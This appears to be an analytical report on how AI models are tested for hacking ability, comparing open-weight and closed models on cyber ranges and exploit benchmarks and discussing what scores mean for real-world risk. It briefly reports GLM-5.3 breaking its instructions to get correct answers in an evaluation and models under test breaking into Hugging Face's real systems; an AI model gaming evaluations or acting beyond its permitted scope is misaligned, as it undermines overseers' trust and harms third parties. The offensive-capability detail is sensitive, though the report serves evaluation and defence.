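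The spacing of closed releases limits how precise the result can be. Anthropic's previous Opus model, 4.5, came out in November 2025. If GLM-5.2 had scored somewhat lower, AISI might have matched it with Opus 4.5 and reported a gap of nearly seven months. CAISI reduces this problem by drawing trend lines through record-setting models and measuring the time between the lines. But a straight line fits badly when a model such as Mythos Preview scores well above it.

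The gap also grows between open-weight releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and matched Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. If no better open-weight model appeared in the meantime, the gap had grown to nearly seven months just before GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June and cut it to four months. Testers usually measure the gap when an open-weight model is released, which is when it is smallest.

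Testers must also decide which release dates to use. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October 2026 but promised the weights only by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so the choice of date could change the gap by up to 12 days. The problem is larger for closed models, which companies have internally before release and may then share only with selected partners, as happened with Mythos Preview. The gap between publicly available models may therefore be smaller than the gap between the best models that exist.

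### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's first public analysis of the gap covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chosen because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. Each model had five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. These are AISI's usual token limits.

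On the narrow tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, so its average score did not come from easy tasks alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

Both models were further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not a leading model at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4 Pro probably trailed the leading closed models by more than seven months on the range. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but fits DeepSeek V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks.

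AISI gives the range results less weight because they come from only a few ranges, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. The pattern is still plausible because a model can solve many short tasks yet fail to complete a long attack. In that case, testing only short tasks would understate how far open-weight models trail the leaders.

In 2025 the gap was larger. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September of that year put them 6 to 10 months behind. American tests from the end of the year fit that estimate. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on Cybench and CVE-Bench:

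| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0% | 50.5% |

In the table, Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Opus 4 on both tests, although Opus 4 was more than five months older. The gap also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4 came out. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Cybench but 24 points lower on CVE-Bench.

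The evidence that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 is reasonable but not strong. The earlier range of 6 to 10 months overlaps with the later range of 4 to 7 months, and the later range is based on only two open-weight models. The difference between the ranges is also about the same as the time between two closed-model releases.

### Why CAISI reported eight months

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. That gap is larger than the five months AISI estimated on narrow tasks, mainly because CAISI's estimate covers four other subjects as well as hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models in mathematics but scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

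On CTF-Archive, the only hacking test in that report, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 32% and Opus 4.6 at 46%. This agrees with AISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weaker of the two. CAISI's table has no score for Opus 4.5, so it can't be used to check AISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched that model.

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 shows more clearly how the gap varies with subject matter, because the same tester calculated the gaps for both hacking and overall ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months.

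CAISI and AISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability using different tasks and methods. CAISI used item response theory to place the models on one scale, while AISI compared success rates directly. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the CTF-Archive puzzles, about seven percentage points fewer than Opus 4.6, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Gap |
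|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
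| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Epoch AI separately estimates, using its index of many hacking tests, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's range.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in exploit development

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and NIST published the joint British and American test a week later. The institutes compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the most capable American models, which they did not name. The decimals in the ExploitBench figures come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

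| Measure | Leading US models, average | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flags captured | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench: arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The American models in this comparison were probably newer than those in CAISI's report of 8 July, where Mythos Preview had the best ExploitBench score, 57.2%. Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but was still far behind because the leading models had improved too.

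How many months Kimi K3 trails closed models depends heavily on which result is used. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so measured by first completion it was about three months behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its average of 17 steps was close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. It did not match Mythos Preview's code execution in ExploitBench, so that gap was already more than three months and still growing.

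The gap measured by first completion is the least reliable of these, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

The average number of steps completed is more stable, but it probably makes Kimi K3 look closer to the leaders than it was. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. AISI earlier estimated that even the first 22 of the 32 steps take less than half of the time an expert would need for the whole attack. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps therefore represents well under half of the work, even though it is more than half of the steps.

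Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern using Irregular's own tests. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages but never completed a scenario. At the end of 2025, all publicly evaluated models had scored zero. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, roughly half a year before Kimi K3.

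Kimi K3 made progress on FrontierCyber but had no verified successes, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol solved about a tenth of the challenges when Irregular first tested it. Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 mainly lacked the reliability to sustain a long operation and turn partial progress into a finished attack, rather than basic security knowledge. That would explain why open-weight models do better on short tasks than on cyber ranges.

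### The autumn releases

In July, AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Some open-weight models had repeated it by autumn.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model found to build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could do this about five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model on the grounds that others would soon catch up, so the finding suits their employer. But they also cite a 17 September assessment by CAISI, which has no such commercial interest, that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

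Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. It is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Moonshot AI tested it on a private set of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the standard defences on.

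The company also removed security-related data from the training of the public version, saying that it did not want open-weight models to advance the limits of hacking ability. It trained another version without these cuts for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
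| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the uncut version's 57-point gain over Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 33.3% also contrasts with its failure to achieve code execution on any ExploitBench vulnerability. ExploitBench covers only one browser engine, so the wide gap it showed in July may not apply to other software. Moonshot AI says that its released model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, but outsiders cannot check this because the test is private.

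AISI independently compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same scaffold and security tools, with no internet access. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released, through an online service. The models attacked three new ranges: Doing Life, a small corporate network with basic protections; Doing Life Advanced, where the attacker starts outside the network and the machines are better protected; and Zero Energy.

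| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | 3 of 10 completed; average step 20 | 2 of 10 completed; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | 1 of 10 completed | None completed; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The gap was about four and a half months, measured by the two models' release dates.

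The similar averages of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the first two ranges are the best evidence here that the models are close, but the results don't show that they are equal. With ten attempts each on Doing Life, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 26 percentage points in Mythos 5's favour to 43 in Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Both models failed on Zero Energy, so that range doesn't show which is stronger either.

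The gap could also be longer, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was compared with only one closed model. If Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would have done as well on these ranges, the earliest closed model to match Kimi would date from April, and the gap would be about six months.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so open-weight models still trail closed ones by that measure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that open-weight models will probably reach the current closed frontier in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Adding four to seven months to December 2026 gives April to July 2027.

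### What an open-weight attack costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than closed models of similar ability, but the saving varies enormously. In its July study, AISI compared costs in two ways, using the developers' list prices:

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average cost of a narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
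| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as Opus 4.6 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. The second comparison includes only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, so it leaves out the harder tasks, where failed attempts might add a lot to a cheap model's cost, as happened in *SEC-bench Pro*.

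Much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost advantage on long runs probably comes from its low price for repeated text. An agent resends the growing record of its work to the model at each step, and developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. In May, according to CAISI, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input and 1.45 cents per million for repeated input. AISI's estimate of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is about 1.2 cents per million, which is below even the May price for repeated input. Nearly all the tokens in the estimate must therefore have been repeats, and the price must have fallen since May.

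The choice of closed model matters as much to the cost comparison. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that it rated almost as capable overall and that had the same score on CTF-Archive. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests in several subjects, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Its very large cost advantage over Opus therefore partly reflects the high price of Opus and is not typical of comparisons with closed models.

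AISI reported that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new ranges cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, including them would raise the cost per success to $140 on Doing Life, where seven failed, and to $420 on Doing Life Advanced, where nine failed. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, and its typical takeover cost $168, so the closed model may be better value for a difficult attack even though each run costs more. AISI published no cost for Mythos 5.

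All these figures assume that the user pays someone else to run the model. An attacker who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring needs hardware that can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even compressed to 8 bits per parameter it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, many times what a single graphics processor has.

### Whether the true gap is larger or smaller

AISI did no specific elicitation for the open-weight models in its July study and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Users can also train an open-weight model further for a particular purpose, so attackers may eventually use a stronger version than the one a tester downloads. Kimi K3's overall estimate may also be too low, because it is based only on ExploitBench, the test where the model was furthest behind.

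Because of Moonshot AI's data cuts, the Kimi K3.1 Pro that the public can download is less capable than the uncut version its developer already had. The gap between open and closed models is therefore not the same as the gap between Chinese and American developers, even though the same few models are usually used to measure both.

Developers may also make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are by training them on public tests or choosing favorable tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6's 60%. Training on public tests is unlikely to explain the four-month gap in hacking, however, because AISI found that gap using private tasks.

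Cheating could also inflate a score. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks when Irregular tested it in October, but broke its instructions to get correct answers in a separate evaluation. Closed models cheat too, so cheating narrows the measured gap only if open-weight models cheat more or testers catch them less often.

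The main reason to expect a larger gap is that these comparisons leave out the best closed models. AISI points out that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, and developers also have unreleased models. But no outsider can say how many months this adds, because no scores for those models have been published.

The gap may also depend on distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its models' outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking.

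Other evidence fits this explanation poorly, though it remains possible. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of what the explanation would imply if Z.ai also relied on distillation. Moonshot AI's score on its own exploit test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% in about three months, even after it removed security-related data. Moonshot AI attributes the new model's general improvement to a large increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Any shortage of hacking examples from Claude therefore did not hold Kimi K3 back for long.

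## Does a high score mean a model could break into a real network?

By December 2026, leading models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real databases, browsers and phones. There is much less evidence that they could take over a company's network while its security staff tried to stop them. Most simulated networks have no one defending them, and the main published tests on real systems either target single products or start the model inside the network.

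### What simulated networks leave out

After Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in April, AISI concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would also succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no defenders, no penalties for triggering alerts, and a route to the goal that its designers had built in.

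In a real company, a security team may spot an intruder, disconnect a machine and change stolen passwords. Without such a team, a model can keep trying until its token budget runs out.

Penalizing models for triggering alerts could change their ranking, because models have improved much less at evasion than at other skills. Irregular also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had clear weaknesses in operational security, which includes keeping an attack hidden, and did worse when it had to make quick decisions. Both weaknesses would matter more against an active defender.

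Simulated networks are also smaller and quieter than real ones, which have employees, cloud services and constant legitimate activity. These differences could make an attack harder or easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

Newer tests include some of the missing features. AISI's Zero Energy range, which both Astra models solved in every completed run, has no planted route. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on the institute's own computer systems.

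| Test | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Monitoring tools that react to the model; simulated employees | Real systems |
| Zero Energy | No planted route; automated protection on individual machines | A security team; cloud services; real users |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | AI defenders that respond during the attack | Human defenders |
| FrontierCyber | Current products with no planted flaw | Penalties for alerts |
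| AISI's cloud exercise | A working organisation's platform and its usual monitoring | An attack from outside |

According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This should separate the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterwards. The first version could not separate them because of a misconfigured router.

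### Attacks against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked the same networks with and without AI defenders to measure the defenders' effect. A defender closed weaknesses and responded to intrusions while the attacker worked. The researchers tried three arrangements: one defender on a machine at a critical point in the network, one on every machine, and one with full control of all the machines.

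| Network | Attacker's success without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

The first two rows show the most effective arrangement, so a typical AI defender might do worse. The defenders were also unusually free to change machines quickly. They finished their first round of security changes within 3 to 15 minutes, a pace that could disrupt employees' work at a company. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks, so both companies could profit from demand for this kind of test.

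An attacker that takes over every machine on an undefended range may take over none when a capable defender is present, so a perfect score without defenders is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded network.

Adding defenders also makes scores harder to compare, because an attacker's score then depends on its opponent. Testers would have to run all attackers against the same defender to rank them, and keep using that defender to track progress over time, since a better one could hide an improvement in the attackers.

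A ranking of models as attackers does not predict which would defend best. The small model alias2-mini captured no flags when it attacked the first group of networks, but it protected their flags as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. On the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. It then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

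### Real products with no planted flaw

A model that finds a flaw in a real product may still be unable to attack someone who uses it. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the faulty code may not run in the product's normal setup, an attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything worth having. Irregular therefore gives the model an objective, such as reading the messages on a phone, and hides a secret value that the model can obtain only by achieving that objective.

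The targets include physical phones and widely used software such as the PostgreSQL database and the FFmpeg video tools. Every model starts with the same access to a given target. In one phone challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions, and in another it can only send the phone a text message. Irregular also includes some older versions of products with known flaws, and labels these separately because they test whether a model can develop an exploit for a flaw, not whether it can find one.

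GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in its first test. Irregular later compared it with GPT-6 Astra on a changed set, with these success rates:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved most on the easy challenges, but it also roughly doubled the success rate on the medium and hard ones.

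Irregular considers scores comparable only if it runs the models on the same version of the test at the same time, which rules out comparing GPT-6 Astra's results with the earlier result of 19 out of 197. A flaw that nobody knew about in June may be public by September, which makes the challenge easier even if the target has not changed.

The flaws that GPT-6 Astra exploited were serious, but most would be only one step in an attack on a company. The database attack gave the model control of the server process, but an attacker would first need network access to the server. For the browser attack, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that isolates web content, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. The phone attack, which changed or deleted text messages, required an app that already had permission to read them.

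OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more complete attack by the same model. In expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This seems to conflict with Irregular's conclusion that the model could not defeat fully hardened targets. The two organisations may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened", and the experts in OpenAI's assessments may have helped the model more. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, since the findings put the model in the company's highest risk category and required stronger safeguards before release. Together, the results suggest that GPT-6 Astra could defeat some well-protected products, but not reliably.

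FrontierCyber also lacks defenders. Irregular says future challenges could require the model to reach its objective without triggering alerts.

### A test on AISI's own platform

AISI tested several leading models on a copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The copy had the same defences and monitoring as the live platform but no real data. The models acted as an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and was trying to reach other people's data. Because they started with this access, the test did not cover the initial break-in.

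Over two weeks, AISI's staff tried three methods. They had models read the platform's source code, let a model explore the running system by itself, and had a security researcher guide a model and approve each action. Reading the code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of those flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to set up but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to check the reports.

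The other two methods both uncovered a serious flaw that AISI had not known about. An ordinary user could link five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the whole attack for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is good evidence that the skills models use on ranges carry over to real networks. Nobody had planted the route, and AISI says the attack required skills similar to those its ranges measure. But the evidence comes from only one platform, and AISI has not said how often the models failed to find the attack.

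The exercise is less useful for ranking models, because AISI did not name them or publish their scores. It reported that every model found something worth fixing, and that the most capable ones linked several flaws into a longer attack. Different models also suited different methods. A company that only wants a list of weaknesses may therefore gain less from the top-ranked model than an attacker who needs to combine several.

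A basic commercial alert system did not flag any of the autonomous model's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. The same attack could therefore go unnoticed at one company and bring a quick response at another, depending on their monitoring.

### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

The largest public argument about whether test scores reflect real ability concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) described the model as "strikingly capable" at security tasks. Anthropic gave access only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Some security experts dismissed the announcement as marketing.

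The evidence for a leap in capability is strongest in exploit development. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a forum summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181.

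*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. In another test, Anthropic gave the model 21 security fixes for the core of Windows, without the source code. From these, the model developed 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, but fewer.

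Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but other evidence supports the conclusion that the leap in exploit development was real. Independent researchers found that Mythos Preview had a large lead on ExploitBench. According to Epoch AI, two companies in Project Glasswing, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also said the model had combined minor flaws into serious attacks.

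The evidence about vulnerability discovery is less clear. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These counts will probably rise further, because organisations often publish a vulnerability some time after finding it.

Several companies in the project also praised the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said it did better than earlier models and found room for improvement even in some well-tested systems. Palo Alto Networks said leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks, but it was also using OpenAI's models, so the result cannot be attributed to Mythos Preview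 alone.

The main rival explanation is extra spending on searches through Project Glasswing's credits and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a test by the security company XBOW. According to The Decoder, XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models had the source code. Mythos Preview also did better than GPT-5.5. These results suggest a real improvement in finding flaws, but XBOW's test is private.

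### One flaw in curl

Sceptics often cited curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described a Mythos Preview scan that reported five vulnerabilities in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). According to ThreatCluster, the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity, while three were false alarms and the last was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools.

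Many people replied that curl is among the most closely checked software in the world, as Stenberg recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The scan therefore measured how much Mythos Preview could add after earlier tools had removed many of the easier flaws. A strong model and a weak one could both find almost nothing in a program checked that closely. The scan did not measure how Mythos Preview would compare with those tools on unscanned code.

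The curl result still shows that the best model did not find many hidden flaws everywhere it looked. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws.

A later report weakens the idea that curl had almost no vulnerabilities left to find. On 5 November, an automated Anthropic scanner sent the project a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers had not yet checked these findings, and only one of the five claims in the spring had held up. But if even a modest share of the 45 were real, the single flaw from the first scan was a poor estimate of how many AI could find in curl.

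### Recognising a flaw and finding it

The other main objection came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. AISLE gave the models the relevant piece of code, in some cases with a hint about what to consider. All eight models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

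The usual reply is that recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it unaided. This is partly because an unaided search can produce many false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and only one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw, but also wrongly flags 5% of sound sections, would report about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw. It would get a perfect score on a test that showed it only the faulty section, but its report would be nearly useless to a programmer.

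The security company Semgrep tested this reply. It gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files containing the same two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed the models to the right part of the file. These results support the view that AISLE's tests were much easier than the task Anthropic had set Mythos Preview.

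AISLE can reasonably answer that software can do some of the narrowing. In a later experiment, its scaffold divided up the code and selected parts for closer study, and the small model GPT-5.4-nano then rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE did not report the same success with the OpenBSD flaw. A good scaffold and enough attempts can therefore make up for some of a cheaper model's weakness, at least for simpler flaws. AISLE did not ask the models to build working exploits, so its results do not weaken the evidence for a leap in exploit development.

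Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Its skill at developing exploits probably helped, because a model can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. This could save a lot of work, since sorting real problems from unimportant ones took more human effort than anything else in AISI's test on its own platform.

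### Do the rankings hold outside the tests?

For exploit development, model rankings have mostly held where anyone has checked. Mythos Preview led Anthropic's other models on ExploitBench and again on Firefox and Windows. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's exploit tests and again on FrontierCyber's real products. There is also some evidence that large gaps between model families hold across tests. Kimi K3, for example, was far behind closed models on both ExploitBench and FrontierCyber.

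Smaller score gaps between model families have hardly been tested in the field. Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the main exploit tests. The published field results do not compare the two on the same real systems with the same budget, so they don't show how much that lead would matter to an attacker.

Most tests before FrontierCyber gave the model a known vulnerability, so there has hardly been a ranking for discovery to check against field results. Those results also depend heavily on how much a company spends, how well others have already searched the code and how many people can check the reports. A model's rank on exploit tests is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws it will find, though it may be a better guide to how many of its reports are worth reading.

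Real break-ins can also require less skill than the hardest tests measure. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. A model far below the top of ExploitBench might manage that, so it could still harm a poorly protected company.

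In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so some models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones. OpenAI has since changed its safeguards.

By late September, software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but Martin found that observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. Models could still be as capable as the tests suggested. Developers had restricted access to some of the strongest models, and victims may take months to discover an intrusion or never report it.

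## What can a comparison between models say about risk?

A comparison can show which model is better at attacking computers, but not which one makes harmful attacks more likely. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what its safeguards stop, what attackers could already do, what an attack costs and how fast defenders respond. A user's level of access can matter more than which model they use. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of one set of exploit tasks for ordinary users and 92% for approved security professionals. Its predecessor's scores were within three percentage points of these in both cases.

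### How a weaker model can add more risk

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra was a much stronger attacker than the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. It reliably took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, which Kimi never did. But the version of Kimi that anyone can download sometimes took over a small, weakly protected network.

Kimi could be more useful than GPT-6 Astra to a criminal who wants to attack a small company. Running such a large model privately takes expensive hardware, but no developer can then filter the criminal's requests or close their account. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses most requests for exploits, and OpenAI could ban the criminal for making them.

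The order could reverse for a spy who stole GPT-6 Astra's parameters, because the spy would have the stronger model and could run it without OpenAI's filters. A risk estimate therefore has to specify the attackers as well as the model.

It also has to account for what those attackers could do before Kimi's release. If they could already use another open-weight model to break into the same small company, the release would add little risk there, however well Kimi scored.

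### Does AI help people who lack the skills?

Most hacking tests measure a model working alone. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it, usually by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants access to the model.

AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks making up a complete attack. Half could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

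The estimated benefit of AI was larger for novices than for people with technical backgrounds. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI. Suppose that half the participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and that about half of these novices completed the easiest chain. The 95% interval for an 18-point gain would then run from about 4 points worse to 40 points better. The speed figures are harder to interpret, because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have affected who finished.

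Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout the attack. Refusals also hindered people with AI. Half met at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

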